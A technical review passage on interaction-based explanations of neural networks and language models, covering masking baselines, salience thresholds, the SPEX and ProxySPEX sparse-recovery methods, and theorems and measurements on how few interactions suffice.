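The exact version of the method must fit every small irregularity in the scores. Li and Zhang therefore let the logical model's output differ from each score by up to 5% of the difference between the scores for the intact and fully masked prompts. Chen and colleagues reduce this limit to 2%. Zhang and colleagues also use 2%, but of the average difference over many inputs, so that the limit isn't too small for a prompt whose two scores happen to be close.

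Li and Zhang describe this as a trade-off between faithfulness and conciseness. Even a small allowance can greatly change the effect of a large group, because the effect of k words combines 2^k scores. For "not very good", the difference between the two scores is 0.9, so a 5% allowance is 0.045 per score. The three-word effect combines eight scores, so it can move by up to 0.36, which would take it from −0.4 almost to zero. With a 2% allowance, it can move by up to 0.14.

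For a group of ten words, the same arithmetic with a 5% allowance permits a change of up to 51 times the score difference. The optimisation would rarely reach that limit, but a lack of large high-order effects still depends partly on how much error the analyst tolerates. Some tolerance is justified because random noise in the scores also grows with order and would otherwise fill the list with meaningless large groups.

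### Thresholds and the reconstruction check

Papers use different thresholds for calling an effect salient. Chen and colleagues keep those above 5% of the largest absolute effect on the same input. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* rescales the absolute effects so that the smallest is 0 and the largest is 1, then keeps those above 0.1. When Zhang and colleagues measure how often interactions recur across inputs, they use the error allowance as the threshold.

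With the first two rules, one very large effect increases the size that the others must reach to be salient, so the same effect may be salient in one prompt but not in another. In the first list for "not very good", the largest effect is −3. The three-word effect of −0.4 is therefore 0.13 on the rescaled measure, which makes it salient with a threshold of 0.1 but not with 0.15.

*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* ranks 50 language models by how much their interactions change when the format of a prompt changes slightly. It tests 16 thresholds between 0.05 and 0.20, and the rankings hardly depend on which one is used. Their average rank correlation is 0.99, where 1 would mean identical rankings, and the lists of the ten most stable models overlap by 96.7%. This is good evidence that the threshold has little effect on comparisons between models averaged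 over many prompts. It doesn't show that any single interaction is reliable, because individual effects can cross the threshold in both directions without changing the averages much.

The full list of effects always matches the scores, so the last step is to test how well a shortened list can rebuild them. Zhang and colleagues keep the 100 largest of about 2,000 effects, add them up for every masked prompt, and add a constant to correct the average error from leaving out the rest. They then calculate R², which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 if the rebuilt scores are no better than always guessing the prompt's average score.

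However, R² weights the intact prompt the same as the other 1,023 inputs, although it is the only one a user would actually type. A shortened list could have an excellent R² and still miss the intact prompt's score by a noticeable amount, so the error on that prompt is worth reporting separately.

The shortened list can still be too long to read in practice. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* finds a close match with the largest 3% or 5% of effects. One of its questions is "Which one of these animals does NOT lay eggs", with four animals as options. The question and options have 13 words in total, which give 8,192 masked prompts and more than 16,000 possible effects, so even 3% would be about 490 effects.

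### Choosing the words

Analysts choose their variables in different ways. Zhang and colleagues pick theirs by hand. For film reviews, Chen and colleagues leave out stop words (common words with little meaning, such as pronouns) and pick ten of the remaining tokens at random. For next-word prediction, they take the first 30 words of a passage, or slightly more, and pick ten meaningful words at random. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* uses every word of a question and its options as a variable, and treats the surrounding template, such as "Answer:", as fixed context.

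Choosing words at random makes it harder to select only those that will produce an attractive example. But it often separates words that belong together, which choosing by hand can avoid.

A word in the fixed context doesn't drop out of the explanation. It is always present, so its effects become part of the effects of the chosen words. If C is the set of context words and the analyst uses only AND effects, the measured effect of a group S is

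Σ I_and(S ∪ C′), summed over all C′ ⊆ C

where the effects inside the sum are those that the analyst would find with every word as a variable. Suppose that a model has a four-word interaction for "raining", "cats", "and" and "dogs". If "and" is a stop word and stays in place, the analyst finds a three-word interaction instead. If "dogs" also happens to be part of the context, the order falls to two. The order of an interaction is therefore the number of chosen words in it, which can be well below the number of words that the model combines.

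Fixed context can hide the effect of a word in an OR interaction. If "boring" is a variable and "disappointing" is context, masking "boring" changes nothing, because "disappointing" alone triggers the interaction. "Boring" gets an effect of zero, and the OR effect becomes part of the constant. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that, with fixed context, the explanation covers only the logic among the selected variables. They omit stop words on the grounds that these interact little with one another, but a word such as "and" can matter in combination with other words, as their example of heavy rain suggests.

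Merging words into phrases changes the effects in a similar way. If "very good" is a single variable, its AND effect with "not" is −3.4, which is the sum of −3 for "not" and "good" and −0.4 for all three words. The merged interaction has two variables although it covers three words, so comparisons of order between studies are unreliable unless the studies define their variables in the same way.

These choices change individual effects, as the arithmetic above shows, but there is some evidence that they don't change broad conclusions. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* repeats its analysis on open-ended tasks with selected words and merged phrases, and reaches the same conclusions about which kinds of models are more stable.

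### What replaces a missing word

Some papers replace a word with a mask token, and others replace the word's embedding with a baseline embedding. The two methods are equivalent when the baseline is the mask token's embedding. The baseline can also be an embedding that belongs to no token, such as an average of many embeddings or one that the analyst has optimised for the purpose.

BERT, an older Google language model that Chen and colleagues also study, has a mask token, but the model was trained to guess the word behind the mask. Chen and colleagues suggest using instead the special token that BERT adds at the start of every text. Zhang and colleagues describe their baseline only as an embedding that represents "a no-information state".

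Most of the newer models have no mask token. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* uses the model's token for unknown words if there is a suitable one, and otherwise its padding token. In many of the 50 models, the padding token also has another use. In most of the Qwen models and in OLMo 2, it marks the end of a text. A model that has learned that this marker separates documents may well treat it as more than a missing word.

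Different models can have different masks, which complicates comparisons between them. The 4-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3 use the end-of-text marker as their mask, while the 8-billion and 14-billion versions use a padding token intended for images. The base version of Qwen2-7B and its fine-tuned counterpart also have different masks. A difference in results between two such models could come from their size, their training or their masks. The paper's main robustness checks vary the threshold, the task and the type of rewording, but not the mask. Repeating the extraction on the same model with a second mask would show how much the choice of mask matters.

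### Reactions to unnatural prompts

The most serious objection to masking is that it produces unusual text. Of the 1,024 masked versions of a prompt with ten variables, 638 keep five variables or fewer and only 56 keep eight or more, so most of the scores that the effects must match come from badly damaged text. If the model reacts to the damage itself, the effects include that reaction.

A model's reaction to masks can look like a combination of words. For example, a model might add up separate contributions from ten words, but give a score 1 lower whenever the prompt contains a mask. An exact AND description then includes an interaction of all ten words with an effect of 1, because only the unmasked prompt avoids the drop. If the score falls by 1 only when every word is masked, the result can be an OR interaction of all ten words. In both cases the effects match every score exactly, even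 though the model doesn't combine any words.

Fixed context reduces the problem, as in the 30-word passages used by Chen and colleagues, where 20 words remain even when all ten variables are masked. In the multiple-choice prompts, only an answer template remains once all the words of the question and the options are masked, and the model's score may then mainly reflect a general preference for one of the letters. That score enters the calculation of every AND effect, apart from any share that the split moves to the OR side.

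*Can We Faithfully Represent Masked States to Compute Shapley Values*, from Zhang's group, proposes a partial solution, which is to learn the baseline values and use the interactions to judge them. The idea is that a poor baseline splits a simple pattern into several. Suppose a network computes (x₁ − 1)(x₂ − 1) and both inputs are 3. With a baseline of 1, the only non-zero AND effect is 4, for the pair. With a baseline of 0, there is a constant of 1, an effect of −3 for each variable and an effect of 9 for the pair. These also add up to 4, but three of the four terms exist only because of the baseline. An analyst who didn't know the formula could try several baselines and choose the one that gives the simplest description.

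Learning the baseline values is better than assuming that zero or a padding token is neutral. But the learning optimises for simplicity, and a baseline that gives a short list may not produce prompts that the model can process normally. The learned values also don't solve the problem of unusual combinations, which affected even the Go network.

Choosing the baseline because it makes the interactions sparse also risks circularity, since the sparsity is then weaker evidence that the network itself uses a few simple patterns. Testing the learned baseline on prompts that weren't used to choose it would help. The language-model studies that replace words with existing special tokens avoid this circularity, but they can't use learned baselines to answer the objection.

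## Finding interactions in long inputs

Each additional input variable doubles the number of model runs that exhaustive extraction needs. Chen and colleagues needed 47 seconds per prompt, and with ten more variables each prompt would take about 13 hours. A 400-word film review has 2^400 masked versions, a number with 121 digits.

*Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* says that extracting every interaction from real prompts is computationally infeasible. Analysts can make the task manageable by selecting ten words or merging words into phrases, but their choice determines in advance which combinations the method can find.

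Finding interactions takes much less computation if only a few groups of words have large effects. Signal processing has methods for recovering a few large numbers from relatively few measurements, as long as the rest are close to zero. Researchers at UC Berkeley have adapted several of these methods to explain models.

### Searching for AND effects directly

*Learning to Understand* (Kang, Erginbas and colleagues, 2024) connects the search for interactions to group testing. The statistician Robert Dorfman proposed pooling soldiers' blood samples so that one negative syphilis test could clear many men. Similarly, an analyst can mask several words together in an otherwise intact text. The score then drops by the sum of the AND effects of all groups that contain at least one masked word. If the score doesn't change, that seems to rule out all these groups. Otherwise, the analyst masks smaller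 sets to locate the effects.

*Adaptive Sparse Möbius Transforms for Learning Polynomials* (Erginbas, Kang and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm whose number of runs grows in proportion to s · d · log(n/d), where n is the number of words in the text, s is the number of non-zero effects and d is the largest number of words in any one effect. For 100 effects of up to five words each in a text of 1,000 words, that is about 3,800 runs, times a constant. The paper also proves that no algorithm can do much better.

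They tested the algorithm on digital circuits and metabolic networks with up to 3,719 variables, but not on language models. It assumes that the scores are free of noise and that the non-zero effects do not cancel each other, and both assumptions are doubtful for language models. An OR pattern violates the second. In the imaginary network C, where either "green" or "hand" is enough, the AND effects are 6.8 for each word and −6.8 for the pair. Masking "green" removes effects of 6.8 and −6.8, which cancel, so the score does not change. The algorithm would therefore rule out every group that contains "green" and attribute the whole 6.8 to "hand".

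Noise is the more general problem. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) reports that the group's 2024 algorithm fails in practice because AND effects amplify small irregularities in the scores. SPEX (Spectral Explainer) therefore recovers a different set of numbers first.

### Fourier coefficients

A Fourier coefficient measures how the score depends on whether an input keeps an even or an odd number of the words in a group. For a group T, it is

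F(T) = (1/2^n) Σ (−1)^|S ∩ T| · v(x_S), summed over all S ⊆ N

The analyst adds the scores of masked inputs that keep an even number of the group's words, subtracts the others, and divides by the number of masked inputs. The three imaginary networks have these coefficients:

| Group | Network A (both words needed) | Network B (separate contributions) | Network C (either word enough) |
|---|---|---|---|
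| empty | −2.9 | −1.2 | 0.5 |
| "green" | −1.7 | −1.7 | −1.7 |
| "hand" | −1.7 | −1.7 | −1.7 |
| both | 1.7 | 0 | −1.7 |

For the pair in network A, the calculation is (−4.6 + 4.6 + 4.6 + 2.2)/4 = 1.7. The empty group's coefficient is the average score. A single word's coefficient is minus half its Banzhaf value, so it is the same in all three networks.

Each coefficient is an average over all the scores, so independent errors largely cancel. An AND effect adds and subtracts scores without dividing, so its errors accumulate. The coefficients contain the same information as the AND effects, and a formula converts one into the other:

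I_and(S) = (−2)^|S| Σ F(T), summed over all T ⊇ S

For the pair in network A, this gives 4 × 1.7 = 6.8. *SPEX* defines its masks with 1 for a masked word in one place and 1 for a kept word in another. The formula requires the second definition. With the first, it would return the OR effects with their signs reversed.

### How SPEX finds the large coefficients

1. **Choose the masks.** SPEX combines eight random patterns in every possible way, which gives 256 masks, and does this for three independent sets of patterns. It then repeats all the masks with different sets of words flipped, so that kept words become masked and masked words become kept.
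2. **Sort the coefficients into bins.** A Fourier transform of 256 scores gives 256 sums, and each sum adds up all the coefficients in one bin. If few coefficients are large, many bins contain only one large coefficient.
3. **Identify the group.** Flipping a set of words reverses a coefficient's sign if the coefficient's group contains an odd number of the flipped words. The sequence of signs over many flips therefore identifies the group. Flipping one word at a time would take 1,000 flips for 1,000 words. SPEX takes its flips from a BCH code, an error-correcting code from digital communications, and needs only about 55. Small coefficients in the same bin can make some signs wrong, and the decoder corrects a limited number of such errors.
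4. **Subtract and repeat.** SPEX subtracts each coefficient it has found from the other bins that contain it. This can leave a single large coefficient in a bin that previously had two.

The recovered coefficients form a surrogate, a simple function that predicts the model's score for any mask. The analyst can calculate AND effects or Shapley values from the surrogate without running the model again.

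In the experiments, the basic decoder can correct up to five errors, and each word in the group counts as one. It can therefore identify a group of five words only if every sign is right. A second decoder also uses how clear each sign is, and tolerates somewhat more errors. Kang and colleagues chose the limit of five because most large coefficients involve fewer than five words.

The number of runs grows slowly with length. Inputs with 12 to 36 variables need 21,504 runs, and inputs with 974 to 1,992 variables need 43,008. With up to 14 variables, running all the masked inputs takes fewer runs than this method. Combining four random patterns instead of eight reduces the number of runs for 1,000 variables to 2,688, with some loss of accuracy.

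### How well SPEX reconstructs the scores

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on 160 film reviews and on 100 examples from each of two question-answering datasets, DROP and HotpotQA. The variables are words in the reviews and in DROP, and whole sentences in HotpotQA. For the reviews, the score is the raw value that DistilBERT, a small language model, computes for "positive". For the questions, the score measures how likely Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct is to produce its entire original answer.

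The table gives R² on 10,000 random masks per input. The comparison methods are the best that assign a value to each variable separately and the best interaction methods that were feasible at that input length.

| Input | SPEX | Best single-variable method | Best other interaction method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 8–15 words | 1.00 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Reviews, 64–127 words | 0.87 | 0.66 | not feasible |
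| Reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 | not feasible |
| DROP, 32–63 words | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| DROP, 512–1,023 words | 0.55 | 0.48 | not feasible |
| HotpotQA, 16–31 sentences | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.72 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 | not feasible |

The paper claims an improvement of up to 20% over single-variable methods on large inputs, and some of the gaps are about that size. For the longest texts, the advantage shrinks to 0.12 for reviews and 0.07 for DROP. SPEX scales to about 1,000 variables, but at that length it leaves more than a quarter of the variation in the scores unexplained for reviews and almost half for DROP.

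The surrogate has an average of 370 coefficients for the shortest reviews and 82 for the longest. R² also falls as reviews get longer, so SPEX may be missing more of the coefficients, and the lower count doesn't show that models process long reviews more simply.

For HotpotQA, Kang and colleagues also compared the interactions with the sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary for the answer. SPEX recovered more of the marked sentences than two other interaction methods. In one text of 128 sentences, its most important three-sentence interaction consisted of exactly the three marked sentences. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) objects that the annotations only list sentences and don't show how they combine, so a method that found the right sentences but misjudged how they interact could score just as well.

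A case study on Llama comes closer to a test. The prompt is a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the people. The model must judge whether the statement "You should not pull the lever" is true. The last sentence of the story says that pulling the lever may strain the reader, who hasn't stretched. This should make the correct answer, "true", easier to reach, but SPEX gave many of the sentence's words negative effects. Removing the sentence raised the model's accuracy from 11.8% to 20.8%.

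### Fewer runs with ProxySPEX

Tens of thousands of runs per input still take a lot of compute for a large model. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduce the number of runs by assuming that large Fourier coefficients are nested, so if a group of three words has a large coefficient, the pairs inside it usually do too. They checked this on 20 film reviews and 20 image captions. When they removed one word at a time from the groups with the largest coefficients, on average more than 80% of the resulting smaller groups were also among those with the largest coefficients.

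ProxySPEX runs the model on random masks and trains gradient-boosted trees to predict the scores. These are small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the previous ones. A tree first splits the masks by whether they keep one word, then splits each part by another word, so it builds larger groups from smaller ones. Evaluating the trees takes little compute, and an exact formula gives their Fourier coefficients. The method keeps the largest coefficients, usually about 200, and can re-estimate them from the original scores.

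The experiments used reviews and DROP passages of 256 to 512 words, HotpotQA texts of 64 to 128 sentences, and captioned images with 60 to 85 words and image patches. For n input variables, they used between 2 and 8 times n · log₂ n runs, which is 4,096 to 16,384 for 256 words. ProxySPEX reconstructed the scores about 15% to 25% better than LASSO with one coefficient per variable. On the reviews and the captioned images, it matched SPEX with about a tenth of the runs. It was only about three times faster on the reviews and five times faster on the images, because training the trees also takes time. The question-answering results are harder to reproduce because the main text and the appendix name different Llama models.

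The nesting doesn't show that language models build large combinations from smaller ones. A pure AND of three words has eight Fourier coefficients of equal size, one for each subgroup, so it is perfectly nested by this measure even though the smaller groups have no AND effects. The nesting does support the use of trees, which performed poorly in simulations without it.

Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) also object, in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, that ProxySPEX returns the trees' interactions rather than the model's. Their alternative, ProxySHAP, also estimates interactions in the part of the score that the trees fail to predict, and adds them as a correction. It had lower error than ProxySPEX across 54 datasets. But the correction becomes unreliable for larger groups and longer inputs, and they recommend it mainly for fewer than 30 variables. The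 result for a document of several hundred words therefore still depends largely on the trees.

### What the AND-OR logical model would add

Fourier coefficients are a poor way to represent the patterns that AND-OR interactions describe. Erginbas and colleagues point out that a single AND of d words spreads over 2^d coefficients. So does an OR, because swapping the kept and masked states turns it into an AND and changes only the signs of some coefficients. The AND-OR model needs one effect for either pattern, while AND effects alone need 2^d − 1 to represent an OR.

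Spreading also makes large groups hard to detect. If "raining", "cats", "and" and "dogs" have a joint AND effect of 4, it appears as sixteen coefficients of 0.25. An AND of ten words with the same effect becomes 1,024 coefficients of about 0.004. A method that keeps only the largest coefficients would discard these, and R² would hardly change because a random mask keeps all ten words only once in 1,024 times. So when SPEX or ProxySPEX finds no large groups in a long text, this is only weak evidence that the model doesn't use them.

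Converting the coefficients to AND effects brings back some of the noise problem. Kang and colleagues call the conversion straightforward, which is true of the algebra, but the formula multiplies by 2^|S|, so an error of 0.01 in a five-word coefficient becomes an error of 0.32 in that group's AND effect. The conversion also relies on inputs the methods rarely test. Random masks of a 400-word review almost always keep between 160 and 240 words, while the AND effect of two words depends on scores with at most two words kept. The surrogate has to extrapolate to those inputs, and a high R² on random masks doesn't show that it extrapolates correctly.

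The most important thing lost is the ability to split the score between AND and OR effects. Butler and colleagues derive a formula for OR effects as well, but each formula applies to the entire score. The analyst therefore gets a complete AND list or a complete OR list, rather than a mixture that describes each part of the score with whichever kind needs fewer interactions. The usual method finds this mixture by adjusting one number for every masked input, which is impossible with 2^400 masked inputs.

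Apparently no method published in 2025 or 2026 extracts AND-OR interactions themselves without all 2^n runs. Zhang and colleagues still fit their logical model to every masked input, and *How Does Parameter Pruning Reshape DNN Representations?* (2026) still solves for the split over every subset of the variables. A workable compromise would be to find the ten most influential words in a document with SPEX or ProxySPEX, then run the exhaustive method on those ten and leave the others in place. This would take only 1,024 additional runs and would replace the random or manual choice of words, but the results would still depend on the words left in place.

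## Proofs and measurements that a few interactions are enough

SPEX and ProxySPEX can search long texts only because they assume that few groups of words have large effects. The exhaustive method runs without this assumption, but its results would be of little use if the assumption were false, since nobody could make sense of 2,000 equally important effects. A short list of large effects would also distinguish a trained network from a table of dice rolls, which universal matching can't do. Zhang's group has tried to show that the lists are short by proving that networks with certain ordinary properties have few large effects, and by counting the large effects in real networks.

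### Three conditions on the network

Ren and colleagues presented the first theorem at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2024. It covers AND effects only and makes three assumptions about the network and the input:

- Order limit: no group of more than M words has an effect, where M is smaller than the number of input variables n.
- Monotonicity: the average score never falls as the number of kept words rises. The average is over all masked inputs that keep the same number of words.
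- Gradual decline: masking does not reduce the average too steeply. Let ū(m) be the average score with m words kept, minus the fully masked score. For any smaller number m′, ū(m′) must be at least (m′/m)^p · ū(m), where p is a positive constant.

Prompts with half their words masked must retain at least half of the average gain in score when p = 1, and at least 35% when p = 1.5.

A stricter version of the order limit requires every derivative of the network's output above order M to be zero. This implies the limit on group size through the Taylor expansion, which writes a function as a sum of products of its variables. Ren and colleagues prove that the AND effect of a group is the sum of all the Taylor terms that contain every variable in the group and no others. A term with five variables has a degree of at least five, so if there are no terms above degree M, no group of more than M variables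 can have an effect. The proof that a few interactions are enough needs only the limit on group size. This helps because many networks contain ReLU units, whose output has kinks, so the high-order derivatives don't strictly exist.

The order limit is an assumption about what networks learn. Ren and colleagues argue that an interaction of 100 words would vanish if any one of them were masked, and that such a fragile pattern would be a sign of overfitting, where the network memorises peculiarities of its training data. *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* (2024) and *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* give the same justification. Some evidence supports the assumption, since the effects of large groups of words were close to zero in three language models, OPT-1.3B, LLaMA-7B and Aquila-7B.

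### From average scores to a count

The proof starts from the sum of the AND effects of all groups of k words, A(k). A random masked input that keeps m of the n words contains a given group of k words with probability (m choose k)/(n choose k). The average score is therefore

ū(m) = Σ [(m choose k) / (n choose k)] · A(k), summed over k from 1 to M

In the invented example "not very good", the effects add up to 1.5 for single words, −2 for pairs and −0.4 for all three words. With two words kept, the formula gives 2/3 · 1.5 − 1/3 · 2 ≈ 0.33. This equals the average of the scores with each pair of words kept, which are −0.5, −1.5 and 3.

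Monotonicity keeps the average ū(m) from being negative, and gradual decline keeps it from exceeding m^p · ū(1). Ren and colleagues show that the equations for m = n, n − 1, …, n − M determine the sums A(k), so these limits on the averages also limit the sums. They write each A(k) as ū(1) times the sum of a leading term, which is at most n^(p+δ), and some lower powers of n. The correction δ can be large when the sums for different group sizes have opposite signs and offset each other in the averages.

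A small sum can still contain many large effects if positive and negative ones cancel. The proof therefore introduces a cancellation factor η(k), which is the sum of the effects of all k-word groups divided by the sum of their absolute values. For the three pairs in "not very good", it is −2/4 = −0.5. If τ is the threshold for a salient effect, then the number of salient interactions of k words is at most

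|A(k)| / (τ · |η(k)|)

which grows like n^(p+δ)/(τ · |η(k)|). The number of possible groups of all sizes grows like 2^n, so for a long enough input the salient interactions would be a tiny fraction of the possible ones, provided that p and δ stay small and η(k) does not shrink too quickly.

In the last step of the proof, the bound is the sum of the absolute effects divided by the threshold, because |A(k)| divided by |η(k)| equals that sum by definition. If the absolute effects sum to 4, at most 26 of them can be 0.15 or larger. This holds for any list of numbers, so the theorem adds only a limit on A(k).

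### How much the conditions guarantee

The order limit alone makes the number of interactions polynomial in n, because there are about n^M groups of up to M words. For example, if M is 2, ten words can have at most 55 AND interactions, from the ten single words and the 45 pairs. The other two conditions matter only if they reduce the number further.

These conditions don't always guarantee sparsity. Suppose a prompt has ten words and the score is 1 if at least one of the first nine is present, and 0 otherwise. The average score is 0.9 with one word kept and 1 with two or more. It never falls as more words are kept, so gradual decline holds with p = 0.16. The group of all ten words has no effect, so the order limit holds with M = 9. But every group formed from the first nine words has an AND effect of 1 or −1, which gives 511 effects of equal size, covering half of all possible groups. The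 theorem is still correct because δ is about 2 here, but with δ that large it doesn't imply sparsity.

Ren and colleagues list OR patterns over many words among the exceptions to sparsity and argue that these patterns violate the order limit M. A pattern violates this limit only if it has more than M words. In their experiments with ten words, M is 9, so the limit excludes only one of the 1,023 possible groups of words.

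The conditions can also fail for a network with a very short list. Network A, which responds only to the complete idiom "green hand", has a single AND effect apart from the constant. Keeping one word does not raise the average score, while keeping both raises it by 6.8, so no value of p satisfies the gradual-decline condition. The conditions are sufficient under the theorem's further assumptions about δ and η, but not necessary.

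Ren and colleagues tested how well these assumptions describe real language models, running the three models on 1,000 sentences from SQuAD, a question-answering dataset, with ten words per sentence as input variables. Monotonicity held for 84.5% to 89.9% of the sentences, and p was mostly between 0.9 and 1.5. They counted an AND effect as salient if it exceeded 5% of the largest one.

| Model | Monotonic sentences | Salient interactions, monotonic | Salient interactions, other sentences | Average actual count in the bound test | Average bound |
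|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 89.9% | 29.1 | 42.7 | 28.7 | 197.8 |
| LLaMA-7B | 84.5% | 50.7 | 79.7 | 50.5 | 293.2 |
| Aquila-7B | 87.5% | 30.2 | 65.9 | 30.1 | 184.2 |

The actual counts are about a sixth of the bound, which is itself well below 1,024. However, the counts vary widely around their averages. For the monotonic sentences in OPT-1.3B, the standard deviation is 52.5, nearly twice the average, so at least one sentence must have more than 120 salient interactions.

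Ten words are also too few to test the predicted growth. When n is 10, n³ is 1,000 and 2^n is 1,024, so a cubic bound would exclude almost nothing. Counting the interactions in the same prompts with 8, 10, 12 and 14 variables would show whether the number grows like a low power of n.

### The 2026 version

The 2024 theorem does not cover the method analysts now use. *Layerwise Change of Knowledge in Neural Networks* (2024) points out that sparsity had not been proved for AND and OR interactions used together, and that it was difficult to check whether a real network fully met the conditions. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* nevertheless cites the theorem as a result about AND-OR interactions.

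Zhang and colleagues address both kinds of interaction in their paper of August 2026. They drop the order-limit and gradual-decline criteria, keep monotonicity, and add smoothness. The average score rises with each additional word, and smoothness means that this rise changes by at most C/n from one word to the next, where C is a constant. They scale the scores so that the fully masked input scores 0 and the intact input scores below 1.

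Smoothness excludes prompts whose score depends on every word being present. If the score is 1 for an intact ten-word prompt and 0 for every masked version, the average score stays at 0 with up to nine words unmasked and rises to 1 with the tenth, which requires C to be at least 10. For a single two-word idiom in a ten-word prompt, a C of about 0.22 is enough. This kind of simple AND pattern therefore satisfies smoothness, although it violated gradual decline.

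The bound on the number of salient interactions is

U = M / (η · ε)

In this formula, M measures how large the effects must be to reproduce the average scores, whereas earlier it was the order limit. It is the smallest total absolute value that the sums of AND effects and OR effects for each group size can have while matching every average within ε. The error allowance ε is also the threshold for a salient effect.

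The cancellation factor η now covers all group sizes together. It is calculated by summing the effects for each group size and kind of interaction, adding the absolute values of these sums, and dividing by the total of the absolute individual effects. η is 1 if all effects with the same group size and kind have the same sign, and 0 if they cancel completely, which makes the bound infinite.

### What the 2026 paper proves, samples and measures

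The formula for U is a mathematical result, but the proof does not supply the values of M and η that make it informative. To find typical values of M, Zhang and colleagues generate 10,000 random sequences of average scores that meet both criteria, for each choice of n, C and ε, and report the 95th percentile of M. The sequences don't come from networks, although the range of C reflects values that the group observed in real ones. Five per cent of the sequences have an M larger than the reported value, and real prompts may not be distributed like the random sequences.

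The 95th percentile of M is at most 7.8 or 108.5, depending on the settings. The bound is M divided by η · ε, but Zhang and colleagues conclude that it is small by comparing M itself with the 2^(n+1) possible effects. With the 2% allowance from their experiments and the average η for language models, 0.376, the bound is about 133 times M. An M of 7.8 then gives a bound of about 1,040, which is half of the 2,048 possible effects for ten variables. An M of 108.5 gives a bound of more than 14,000, which rules out nothing for ten variables but would be a strong restriction for twenty, which have about two million possible effects.

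The bound is fairly loose even for the most favourable sequence. If the intact score is close to 1, the effects must add up to nearly 1, so M can't be much below 1 and the bound can't be much below 130. The counts in real networks are lower, so the measurements are stronger evidence of sparsity than the theorem is.

They measure η in real networks and say they don't derive its distribution theoretically. In language models, η averages 0.376 and exceeds 0.1 for over 96.6% of prompts. In image networks, it averages 0.247 and exceeds 0.1 for over 86.9% of images. The bound depends on 1/η, so it is almost four times as large for an input with an η of 0.1 as for one with the language-model average.

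The two criteria can't replace this measurement, because they concern only averages. Suppose each of ten words adds 0.1 to the score. If every group of five words also gets an AND effect, 0.05 for half of the 252 groups and −0.05 for the other half, the added effects cancel in every average. Monotonicity and smoothness still hold, but the number of AND effects grows from 10 to 262. Only η changes, falling from 1 to 0.07. Few language-model prompts have such a low η, so this kind of cancellation seems to be uncommon in the tested models. But calculating η requires extracting all the effects first, and the analyst can then count the large ones directly.

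The bound M/(η · ε) also requires M and η to come from the same list of effects. M is the smallest total that fits the averages, while the extraction method minimises the sum of individual absolute effects. If the extracted effects have a larger total per group size than M, the limit that applies to them is higher than M/(η · ε).

### How many interactions the experiments find

Zhang and colleagues made their measurements on language models using 100 sentences on topics such as economic policy, public health and the collapse of cryptocurrencies. Each sentence had ten input variables, and the target was the model's predicted next token. The models were five versions of Qwen2.5 with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, smaller models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained to imitate its answers), and Microsoft's Phi-4.

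They also tested four image networks on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, one from each category. They divided an early layer's output into 25 blocks, used the ten most active blocks as input variables, and left the rest unmasked. For PointNet, a network that classifies three-dimensional objects, the variables were nine parts of a motorbike, such as the seat and the front wheel.

The average number of salient interactions per input ranged from 10.2 to 79.1 across models, or from 0.5% to about 4% of the 2,048 possible effects among ten variables. Other studies by the group and its collaborators report similar numbers.

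| Study | Networks and inputs | Salient interactions per input |
|---|---|---|
| Li and Zhang | small networks on tables, images and 3D objects | about 20–80 |
| Ren and colleagues | three language models, AND effects only | about 29–51 on average, monotonic sentences |
| *Layerwise Change of Knowledge in Neural Networks* | networks for handwritten digits (MNIST) and small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 21.8 and 45.6 on average |
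| *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* | language models, ten random words per prompt | 50–150 |
| Zhang and colleagues | language, image and 3D-object networks | 10.2–79.1 on average |
| *How Does Parameter Pruning Reshape DNN Representations?* | several networks, 100 inputs | typically up to about 50 |

The studies use different thresholds and choose their variables differently, so we can't use their numbers to rank the networks. But in all of them, most possible effects are small, and inputs with about ten variables have tens of large ones.

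Zhang and colleagues found no clear change in sparsity with model size. They take this as evidence that sparsity is "an intrinsic organizing principle" of what a network learns. But sparsity would also stay about the same across model sizes if it came from something the tests share, such as the extraction method, the choice of ten meaningful words, or the way average scores respond to masking.

### How well a short list rebuilds the scores

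Even if only a few effects are large, a thousand small ones could add up to a considerable part of the score. But when Zhang and colleagues rebuilt the scores from the 100 largest effects, they obtained an R² of 0.997, with a variation of 0.002 across models. This means the typical error is about 5% of the typical spread of an input's scores.

This very good fit shows that the networks' scores have a regular structure. If the 1,024 scores of a ten-word prompt were independent random numbers, the 100 largest Fourier coefficients would explain only about 43% of their variation.

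The result doesn't quite show that the salient interactions are sufficient, because the scores were rebuilt from 100 effects, which is more than the average number of salient interactions in any of the models. In the model with an average of 10.2, about 90 of the 100 effects were typically below the threshold. An R² for the salient interactions alone would be a more direct test.

Chen and colleagues report that salient interactions alone gave a good match to BERT's scores on film-review sentences with 15 tokens. They treated every token as an input variable, so each sentence had 32,768 masked inputs and no fixed context. This is a harder test than one with ten chosen words, but it covers only a small, older model.

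### What else could make the list short

The penalty in the extraction method favours short lists of interactions, but it can't fully explain why the lists are short. A description that uses only AND interactions leaves nothing to optimise, so if Ren and colleagues applied the AND formula as they define it, the penalty did not affect their count of 29 to 51 interactions.

A more serious problem is that the list can be short even for a network that recognises no phrases. For example, an imaginary model could score a ten-word input by squaring the number of words kept, from 0 for none to 100 for all ten. The score rises with more text, whatever the words mean. The model has an AND effect of 1 for each word and 2 for each pair, or 55 effects in total. All of them are salient by the rule of 5% of the largest effect, and together they match every score exactly. None of them cancel, so no AND-OR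 split can have a lower penalty.

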